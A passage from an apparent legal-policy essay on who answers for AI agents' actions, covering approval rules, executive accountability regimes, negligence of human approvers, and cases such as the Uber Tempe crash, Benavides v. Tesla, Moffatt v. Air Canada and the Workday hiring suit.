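A business that meets all three conditions is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, the National Law Review notes. The rules then don't require it to notify applicants, let them opt out or explain how it used the technology. Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications a year. Clicking "reject" or "accept" after ten seconds on each would take about 14 hours in total, while spending five minutes on each would take about 417 hours. Only the five-minute review looks like real analysis, but an employer that spends ten seconds may claim the same exemption unless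 a regulator examines its records.

California's definition also leaves out some decisions that the SCHUFA approach might cover. An earlier draft included technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which is close to the court's idea of drawing strongly on a score, but the final version dropped this. A recruiter's use of a ranking tool could therefore fall outside California's definition if the recruiter analyses each application but gives the ranking great weight, while a European court might still treat the ranking as a decision.

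The AI Act also gives developers an incentive to avoid the high-risk classification. A developer can decide that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk because it does only a limited job, such as checking past human decisions for unusual patterns, provided it doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily even on a tool meant only to support them. Article 14's protection against automation bias doesn't apply to a tool classified this way, and no authority reviews the developer's assessment before the system goes on the market.

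A better rule would keep the duties to notify people, explain decisions and hear complaints, whether or not a person approved the decision. Companies would then have less reason to hire someone just to click "approve", and could add human approval where it catches mistakes.

### Executives with named duties

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes individual executives answer for parts of a financial firm, but it doesn't require anyone to approve particular decisions. It began with banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It now covers most financial firms.

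Regulators must approve senior managers before they take up their posts, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. To act against a manager over a firm's breach, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity involved, and that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. An earlier version of the law would have required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect.

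Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide claims about disputed card payments, and the agent breaks the rules on complaints by wrongly refusing thousands of customers. To defend herself, the executive in charge would need to explain how the bank tested the agent, what limits it set, which reports she received and what she did when complaints rose. It wouldn't be enough to say that she never saw the refusals.

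Having staff approve each refusal might be one reasonable step, but it might not be enough. If her own reports showed that staff approved everything within two seconds, a regulator could ask why she kept relying on their approval. The test therefore gives her a reason to find out whether approval works, whereas Article 22 encourages a company to have a formal approval step.

A case from before the spread of AI agents shows how this can work. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had breached a related conduct rule by not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly managed the supplier running the project. He had to answer for how far the bank relied on another company's assurances,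 though nobody expected him to approve every technical change. A bank that buys an AI agent relies on the agent's developer in much the same way.

The regime has all the parts of accountability that Bovens describes. But it covers only finance, and regulators have rarely fined senior managers for such failures. Managers can also treat "reasonable steps" as a paperwork exercise. The standard is especially vague for AI agents, because there is little settled practice to judge an executive against. The regime also doesn't compensate customers, which other rules cover.

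### Voluntary frameworks

Under Singapore's framework for agentic AI, organisations should "make humans meaningfully accountable", which covers both allocating responsibilities and requiring approval at important checkpoints. IMDA also states that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. The May 2026 version distinguishes companies that provide an agent platform from those that build applications on it, which should make it easier to work out who controlled what.

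Its most useful addition is that organisations should regularly audit human oversight and monitor how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times could reveal an employee who approves 200 refunds in four minutes. The override rate, like an approval rate, reveals little unless the shop also plants errors for employees to catch.

The framework is voluntary, though the law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework can help a company prepare its explanation, but other laws have to provide the forum that demands one.

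The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, sorts the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and for organisations to define and document who oversees each system, but it doesn't require a person to approve every output.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets out how an organisation should manage AI as a whole. It covers roles, impact assessments, internal audits and corrections when something goes wrong. Unlike NIST's framework, it lets a company seek certification from an outside auditor. The certificate covers the company's management system rather than the quality of each decision. An auditor could confirm that the shop had named an owner for its refund agent and reviewed her reports every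 quarter without measuring how many bad refunds her staff let through.

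## Liability when a person approved the action

If a person approved an AI system's action, anyone harmed by that action has one more possible defendant. If the approver was negligent, her employer usually has to pay. But the approval can weaken the claim against the developer, which may argue that the approver's decision, rather than its software, caused the harm.

Suppose the shop's agent also handles returns. A customer sends back a $30 heater and writes that it sparked. The agent proposes to refund the customer and resell the heater, but the approval screen shows only that the customer "was not satisfied". A clerk approves the proposal. The heater sets fire to the next buyer's curtains, and he burns his hands putting out the flames.

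### Negligence at 400 approvals a day

In the US, Britain and other common-law countries, the buyer would generally have to prove four things to win a negligence claim against the clerk:

- Duty. She owed him reasonable care. This is usually easy to show when carelessness could foreseeably injure someone, and harder when the only loss is money.
- Breach. She took less care than a reasonable person in her position would have taken.
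- Causation. Proper care would have prevented the injury, and the injury is closely enough connected to her carelessness for the law to count it.
- Damage. He suffered a real loss, here his burns and his curtains.

Breach and causation are the difficult parts. Suppose the clerk approves 400 actions in an eight-hour day, which gives her at most 72 seconds for each. If reading the customer's email, the order and the policy takes three minutes, checking every action properly would take 20 hours. No reasonable person could do that in a day, so failing to read every email may not be a breach. Approving 50 returns at once without looking at the screen probably would be.

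Even then, the buyer might lose on causation. If the approval screen didn't mention the sparks and the clerk couldn't open the email, checking more carefully wouldn't have helped, so her carelessness didn't cause the fire. A bad approval screen can therefore protect the clerk from liability, but it doesn't protect the shop that chose it.

The buyer would probably prefer to sue the shop anyway, because it has more money and may have insurance. An employer is normally liable for negligence its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The shop may also have been negligent itself, by setting a workload that made proper review impossible or by buying software that hid safety complaints.

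The second route matters because it doesn't require the clerk to have been careless. If the shop defends her by proving that she did everything anyone could do in 72 seconds, the buyer can use the same evidence against the shop.

The first route can fail if the approver isn't an employee. A shop that sends its approvals to freelancers or an outsourcing firm may argue that someone else has to pay for their mistakes. The buyer could still claim that the shop chose or supervised them badly, but he would have more to prove.

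### The developer's defences

If the buyer also sued the developer, the developer would probably blame the clerk. It might argue that her approval broke the chain of causation, meaning that her decision was so independent of the software's mistake that the law should treat it as the real cause. This argument could succeed if she knew about the sparks and approved the heater anyway. It is much less likely to succeed if she missed them, because carelessness that a defendant could have foreseen generally doesn't break the chain.

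Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed that missed errors are very foreseeable, so a company that sells approval screens should expect some people to click "approve" without noticing a problem.

The developer might also argue that it had warned a skilled intermediary. American courts developed this defence mainly for prescription drugs. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by giving an adequate warning to the doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe. An AI developer could similarly argue that it warned the shop that the agent's summaries sometimes omit safety complaints.

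The comparison is reasonable for the physicians who approved acne prescriptions in the first stage of Utah's pilot, since they had the training to act on a warning, but it is poor for a clerk who has never seen the developer's documentation. The defence also mainly answers complaints about missing warnings, so it wouldn't usually defeat a claim that the developer designed the summaries badly.

### The moral crumple zone

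These rules leave room for a court to look past the approver, but employers, prosecutors and the public might not. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. She named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, much of the blame fell on operators who had been struggling to understand what automated systems were doing.

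Passi and Singh apply the idea to people who use AI agents, whom they also call "liability sponges". They worry that these users will remain formally accountable but no longer see how the agent makes decisions.

Someone is in a moral crumple zone only if she had little control and took more of the blame than that control justified. Many people blamed for an accident deserve it, so both conditions need checking in each case.

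### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", because the car didn't wait for her approval, but the case raises the same question of how to divide blame between a person and a system.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which is the source of the times below.

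| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The car determines that a crash is imminent and leaves the response to the driver |
| About 1 second | The driver looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver begins to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Records from the driver's streaming account showed that a television show had been playing throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's control screen, but the car's data showed that she had not touched the screen around that time.

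The driver could probably have prevented Herzberg's death. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds before the crash, and that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Four nights later, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

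Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic brakes whenever its own self-driving system was running. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its automatic brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

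Uber designed its system not to brake hard in an emergency if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. The company had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog USA. A camera recorded the drivers, but Uber rarely checked the footage. This driver had covered the route 73 times in self-driving mode and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

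The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. It called the driver's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars people from using its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

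Only the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and in 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Tempe is therefore only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear view and a job that was mostly watching the road, so she had considerable control and was rightly blamed for not using it. But the company had made it much more likely that one person's distraction would be enough to kill someone, and the criminal law held only her responsible.

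The case for blaming her would be weaker if she had been watching the road and the car had swerved at the last moment. A person who approves an action can be closer to that situation, because the mistake may not be visible on their screen.

### Dividing the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it.

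McGee was even easier to blame than the driver in Tempe. He had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he later accepted that driving safely was his responsibility. Tesla (2025) argued that he alone had caused the crash and that no car on the market in 2019 could have prevented it.

This defence had worked before. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The claimant in that case was the driver, but the victims in Benavides were not driving, so McGee's carelessness was no reason to deny them compensation.

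In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused to dismiss the claim that Autopilot was badly designed. The judge explained that an injury can have several legal causes, and that a defendant's conduct doesn't have to be the only or even the main one. The driver, McGee, had admitted that he was responsible for driving safely, but this didn't mean that he alone was responsible for the crash.

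According to the order, Autopilot also locked him out 23 times for not paying attention in the three months he owned the car. He often got around this by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and carrying on. Tesla recorded the lockouts but didn't give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the feature. Tesla instructed drivers in the owner's manual to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him turn it on elsewhere. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake for them.

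In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums that Tesla was ordered to pay:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
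| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The compensation covers only Tesla's share of the losses. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, and Tesla's 33% of that is $23.1 million. On the same basis, the losses of both sets of claimants came to about $129 million, and McGee's share was about $86 million. The claimants had sued McGee separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025). The punitive damages are meant to punish Tesla, so they don't measure its share of the harm.

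In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is a brief from July.

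*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering a safety feature that a reckless driver misused, and that manufacturers will respond by offering fewer such features. It adds that the changes the claimants wanted had drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane might also brake for things that aren't there, and the car behind could hit it.

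The claimants' case was weakest on whether the crash would have happened without Autopilot. One of their experts admitted that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for his phone without it, and drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. But Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times, so it is hard to argue that Tesla couldn't have foreseen his inattention, and a longer suspension after repeated lockouts would have been a modest change.

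The claims against Tesla were for a defective product rather than negligence, and McGee was supervising a car rather than approving its actions. Still, the reasoning about causation would help the buyer of the heater. Like Tesla, a developer whose records show that a shop's clerks approve everything within two seconds can see that the safeguard it relies on isn't working. The shop can see this too. If a jury put 67% of the fault on the clerk, the shop, as her employer, would normally have to pay her share, whereas McGee had no employer to pay his.

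### Whether overseers feel responsible

A jury's view of who was responsible may differ from the overseer's own. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when software limits what they can do, in *Don't blame me*. They analysed results from 274 people recruited online, who each watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the person had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do.

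The screen always showed six possible actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select from six, four, two or only one. They could also reject every action. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was available. In the tenth, the researchers made the drone crash whatever the participant chose, then asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

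People who could select only one action felt significantly less responsible than the other three groups. Having two options rather than six made no significant difference. The one-option group also felt they had less influence on the outcome and knew less about the situation. All the groups rated the developer's responsibility similarly, so the one-option group didn't shift responsibility to the developer.

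Much like someone at an approval gate, participants in the one-option group could accept the system's proposal or reject it. They rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that refusing was a "pseudo-choice", since it couldn't get the drone out of trouble. The group also made the most accurate decisions, but only because the software had already removed the wrong answers.

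The experiment suggests that a company can make someone formally responsible for a decision without her feeling that she made it. The clerk, for example, might not feel that she decided to sell a dangerous heater. But the experiment measured people's feelings about a simulated crash with no real consequences, and the participants weren't trained overseers. It doesn't show whom a jury would blame, or that people who feel less responsible check less carefully.

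### Should the approver be liable?

The best argument for holding approvers liable is that people who expect to answer for a decision tend to check more, as the 1996 experiment by Mosier and others found. Liability also gives the victim a clear defendant. The buyer may not know which company trained the model or wrote the software that summarised the complaint, but the log records who clicked "approve" and when.

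*The AI Criminal Mastermind* makes a related proposal for criminal law. It considers AI agents that hire people online for tasks, some of which turn out to be part of a crime. Under the existing principle of innocent agency, a hired person's guilt is likely to depend on what they knew. The paper would go further and make both users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they meant no harm.

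This makes some sense for people who choose freely whether to take a job and can ask what it is for. It makes less sense for a clerk who must clear 400 approvals before she goes home and can't slow the queue, redesign the screen or replace the agent. Threatening her with liability may make her read a little more carefully, but she still wouldn't have another 12 hours to do it. She might instead reject anything doubtful, which would protect her but harm customers with valid claims.

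Few clerks could pay damages for a serious burn, so the victim would still need compensation from the employer or its insurer. If the shop can end the matter by dismissing the clerk, it also has less reason to fix the software that didn't mention the sparks, and the next clerk would have the same screen and workload.

The argument for personal liability is much stronger for a surgeon or an engineer with years of training, professional insurance and the standing to refuse. The clerk also gave approval but, unlike them, had no realistic chance to prevent the harm.

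A fair rule would therefore let the victim recover from the employer whenever a negligent approval caused the harm, or whenever the employer's own arrangements made proper approval impossible. The approver should answer personally only if the employer can show that it gave her what she needed. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. For the clerk, that would mean:

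- Time. At three minutes each, she can review at most 160 actions in eight hours. The shop would have to cut her queue by more than half, perhaps by sending her only the risky ones, or hire more people.
- Information. She can open the customer's original message, and she has been trained to spot safety complaints and told that the agent sometimes leaves them out.
- Authority to refuse. She can hold back the heater without losing pay or missing a target, and someone will then inspect it. If refusing only sends the same proposal back to her an hour later, she doesn't have a real choice.

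The employer should have to prove these things because it sets the workload and keeps the records. A signed training form wouldn't be enough if the timestamps showed 400 approvals a day.

This rule wouldn't excuse everyone who approves or supervises a machine. The driver in Tempe had almost six seconds to react, a clear road ahead and full authority to brake, so she would still have had to answer for watching her phone. Uber would also have had to answer for removing the second person from the car and rarely checking on the driver who remained.

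The rule would make approval more expensive, and some employers might respond by removing the approver. The shop could let its agent put returned heaters straight back on sale. It would save the clerk's wages and could no longer be liable for her mistakes, but it would still have sold the buyer a heater that another customer had reported as dangerous.

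## Liability when no one approved the action

Without the clerk, the man who burned his hands has one fewer person to sue, but he can still sue the shop and perhaps the agent's developer. He no longer has to show that someone checked the heater carelessly, and can instead question the shop's decision to let software put returned heaters back on sale.

### Carelessness before the action

A shop can be negligent in how it sets up, tests or supervises an agent. A California Legislature analysis of a 2025 bill cites the duty to take ordinary care as the state's general rule, and that duty applies whether or not anyone looked at the particular action. The shop might therefore have breached its duty months before the heater went back on the shelf.

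The buyer's case depends partly on how easily a test would have exposed the fault. Suppose the agent ignores one in ten complaints about dangerous goods. If the shop had tried it on 20 such complaints before launch, it would have had about an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. A shop that skipped the test would struggle to argue that it took reasonable care. But if the agent ignores one complaint in 10,000, even a test with 200 complaints would have had only a 2% chance of revealing the fault. The buyer would then probably lose on causation, because proper testing wouldn't have prevented his burns.

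Leaving people out can be negligent. If customers mention sparks, smoke or burning in five returns a day, an employee could read all five in 15 minutes, so the shop would find it hard to justify letting the agent handle them alone. Nobody would expect the shop to have an employee inspect every returned scarf, though.

People who are harmed can't win a negligence claim if everyone took proper care, as with the 3 a.m. fraud that nobody could have foreseen. This is the legal side of the responsibility gap. Other kinds of claim cover some of these cases.

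### What a company's system tells its customers

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could travel first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its answer linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such discount after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't refund the difference.

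Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as negligent misrepresentation, in which a business carelessly gives a customer false information and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

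Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the discounted price with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

He didn't need to know whether anyone at the airline had approved the chatbot's answer. By the same reasoning, if the shop's agent tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat when the limit is 30, the shop may have to compensate her for relying on that answer.

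The decision is famous but has limited weight as precedent, because a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts and Air Canada defended itself badly. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without producing them. Rivers found that it had failed to take reasonable care, so an airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully might have had a better defence.

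### Ruling out one excuse

California has since barred a similar excuse by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316 and in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts connects the rule to the line from IBM's supposed 1979 training manual, reasoning that if a computer can't be held accountable, the people who built, modified or deployed it must be.

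Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. After the 3 a.m. fraud, the shop couldn't defend itself by saying the agent had acted alone, but it could still argue that nobody could have predicted the trick, or that the developer had hidden a weakness. The customer whose refund went to the fraudster would still need a valid claim against the shop, because the statute removes a defence without creating a new right to sue.

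### Why accountability doesn't pay the customer

Suppose the head of customer service explains the 3 a.m. payment to the board, and the board cuts her bonus. That is accountability in Bovens's sense, but the customer has received nothing. To make the shop pay, the customer needs a law or contract that entitles her to compensation for the kind of loss she suffered.

The rule Boinodiris and Parker propose for IBM's customers has the same limit. Whoever signs off on an agent is accountable for relying on it, but doesn't thereby owe damages to everyone it harms. A company can also owe damages when nobody in it deserves blame, or owe someone an explanation for a harm that no law compensates. For example, a shop's agent might wrongly accuse a customer of fraud in a private message, and the shop might correct the mistake an hour later. The customer deserves an explanation and an apology, but may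 have no loss that a court would compensate.

Good accountability can still help her win a claim, because the owner's test results, limits and complaint records are the evidence a court needs to decide whether the shop was careful. The same evidence can also help the shop if it was careful.

### Software as a product in the EU

Victims can win a product liability claim without proving that anyone was careless. They have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, as the claimants argued in Benavides v. Tesla. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems used through the cloud. It covers products put on the EU market or into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The previous directive,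 from 1985, still covers older products.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release, and when it left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates. The maker of a learning lift can therefore still have control after the lift begins adapting to its passengers, which is when Matthias thought the maker lost it.

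Part of the gap he described remains, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available, both when it released the product and while it still controlled it. EU countries may remove this defence for particular types of product.

"Manufacturer" includes the developer, a company that brands the product as its own, and a company that builds software for its own use. A shop would therefore be a manufacturer if it wrote its own refund agent, but usually not if it bought one. The directive also covers some of the toolmakers that the AI Act's categories leave out. If the developer built another company's recall checker into the agent, and the checker wrongly cleared the heater for sale, the injured buyer could claim against both companies. But if the developer had only made it technically possible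 to connect a checker, and the shop had added it, the developer wouldn't be liable for the checker's defects.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table assumes that the agent was defective and caused the harm.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Resells a dangerous heater, which burns a buyer's hands | Yes, for personal injury |
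| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, for the loss of private data |
| Deletes a shop's accounting records | No, because the data are professional |
| Sends someone's savings to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Rejects a job applicant because of her age | No, because the harm is discrimination |

Other laws may cover the last three. Still, refund, shopping and payment agents are much more likely to lose people's money than to injure them, so the directive doesn't cover the harm they are most likely to cause. The French trade publication ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with a warning from JPMorgan Chase in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses. Under the directive, a company can't use a contract clause against an injured person.

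The directive makes defects easier to prove. If the buyer presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the agent was defective. It must also presume a defect if the buyer shows that the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or that it didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the buyer suffered. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems might count as such rules once they apply. A developer that had ignored Article 14 could then face action by a regulator as well as a claim for damages that is easier to prove.

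### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove when AI was involved. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued on October 22, 2026, about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovation. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

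Financial losses and discrimination make a stronger case for a new law than Van Sparrentak's example, because the product directive will already cover defective software that injures someone the way a charger might. Harm during testing, which she also wants a new law to cover, makes a stronger case too. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible before a product is released commercially. The product directive may not apply then, since it covers products only once a company has put them on the market or into service.

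Kokalari's answer has a gap too. The AI Act gives companies duties and lets regulators fine them, but the fines go into public funds. To get compensation, an injured person needs a right to damages under another law.

### Whether a vendor can be its customers' agent

The most closely watched American case concerns discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. According to his complaint, as described in Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*, they all rejected him, often within minutes and before anyone there had opened his file. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

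US employment law covers employers and their agents, in the older legal sense of those who act for others. Mobley argued that because employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday, the company was their agent and directly liable for discrimination.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let this argument go ahead. She read the complaint as describing software that was "participating in the decisionmaking process", since it recommended some candidates and rejected others. She contrasted it with a spreadsheet program that an employer might use to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The program's maker wouldn't be the employer's agent, because the employer would have made the decision itself.

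The case grew in May 2025, when Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue their age claims together. Workday had by then disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on June 22, 2026, she refused to dismiss most of the latest claims. Workday says that the allegations are false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions. In July, while the two sides were still exchanging evidence, a federal judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal one of the age-discrimination questions, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

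For now, a vendor can face a lawsuit as its customers' agent, but no court has decided that Workday discriminated against anyone. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Mobley still has to prove that employers relied on the software as he says they did.

Chang thinks the same reasoning should apply to software that only makes recommendations if recruiters almost never override it. In that case, he argues, the vendor is in effect making the decision and should count as an agent. This would make it harder for a vendor to avoid liability by pointing to a nominal human in the loop. A vendor would have a better defence if its customers weighed the software's recommendations against other evidence.

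Even after such rulings, employers will probably remain targets for discrimination claims, according to *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026). SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns that vendors and employers could become jointly liable and then dispute who must reimburse whom.

### How contracts move the loss

The outcome of that dispute would depend largely on the contract between the two companies. A liability cap limits how much one company will owe the other. A disclaimer excludes a company's liability for certain losses entirely. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs if a particular kind of claim arises.

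Microsoft's best-known indemnity for AI, the Customer Copyright Commitment, covers copyright claims. Suppose the shop uses Microsoft's Copilot to write product descriptions, and a rival sues because one description copies its catalogue. Microsoft promises to defend business customers in such cases and pay any judgment or settlement, provided they used the required filters and didn't set out to copy anything. Segal McCambridge's *Microsoft Corporation Leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Bearing Liability* (2024) points out that Microsoft hadn't explained how it would judge a customer's intent, which might let it refuse coverage.

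The commitment fits Microsoft's principle that people should be accountable for AI systems, since Microsoft builds the filters and accepts the risk that they fail. But it is much narrower than the principle. If Copilot wrongly described a heater as safe for bathrooms and a customer got an electric shock, the commitment would not protect the shop, because it covers only copyright.

IBM's slogan, "accountable, not immune to liability", is about what the law should do, but a contract can give a vendor much of the benefit of immunity without any change in the law. If a contract caps liability at $20,000, a vendor whose software causes a $100,000 loss avoids at least 80% of it, though it is not immune. Neither company's principle rules out such a cap, so a customer of IBM or Microsoft has to check its agreement for caps, exclusions and indemnities. Fellows advises employers to also check what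 a vendor promises about bias testing and whether the agreement lets them audit its software.

### A $100,000 loss: an illustrative example

In this invented example, a hotel orders 200 heaters for a new wing and tells the shop when the wing will open. It later emails to ask about delivery. The shop's agent misreads the question as a cancellation, cancels the order and sells the heaters to other customers. The hotel opens late and loses $100,000 in bookings. The vendor that supplied the agent has capped its liability to the shop at $20,000.

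The shop promised heaters and didn't deliver them, and a claim for breach of contract usually doesn't require proof of carelessness. The hotel can therefore seek the full $100,000 from the shop, as long as the shop could have foreseen the loss and its terms of sale don't validly limit the claim. This is true whether a clerk approved the cancellation, a named owner had approved only the agent's scope, or the agent had no owner.

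The hotel would have much more trouble suing the vendor. It has no contract with the vendor, and common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence. The EU's Product Liability Directive wouldn't help either, because the hotel is a business and lost only money.

How the shop and the vendor share the loss is a separate question. We assume here that a court divides the loss according to fault and then applies the cap.

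| Who approved what | Vendor's share of the fault | Vendor's share before the cap | Vendor pays | Shop bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approved the cancellation with the hotel's email on her screen | 40% | $40,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| A named owner approved only the agent's scope, which barred it from cancelling large orders | 90% | $90,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| The agent had no owner, and nobody had set any limits | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

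The owner's careful limits more than double the vendor's share of the fault compared with the clerk's case. The shop still saves nothing, because the cap applies to any share above 20%. In practice, the clerk is unlikely to pay any of the $80,000, and the owner may have to explain the loss to the board but would not owe the hotel anything. The shop with no owner could lose even more than the table shows. If nobody kept the logs or the test results, it might be unable to prove that the vendor was at fault, and would then bear the whole $100,000.

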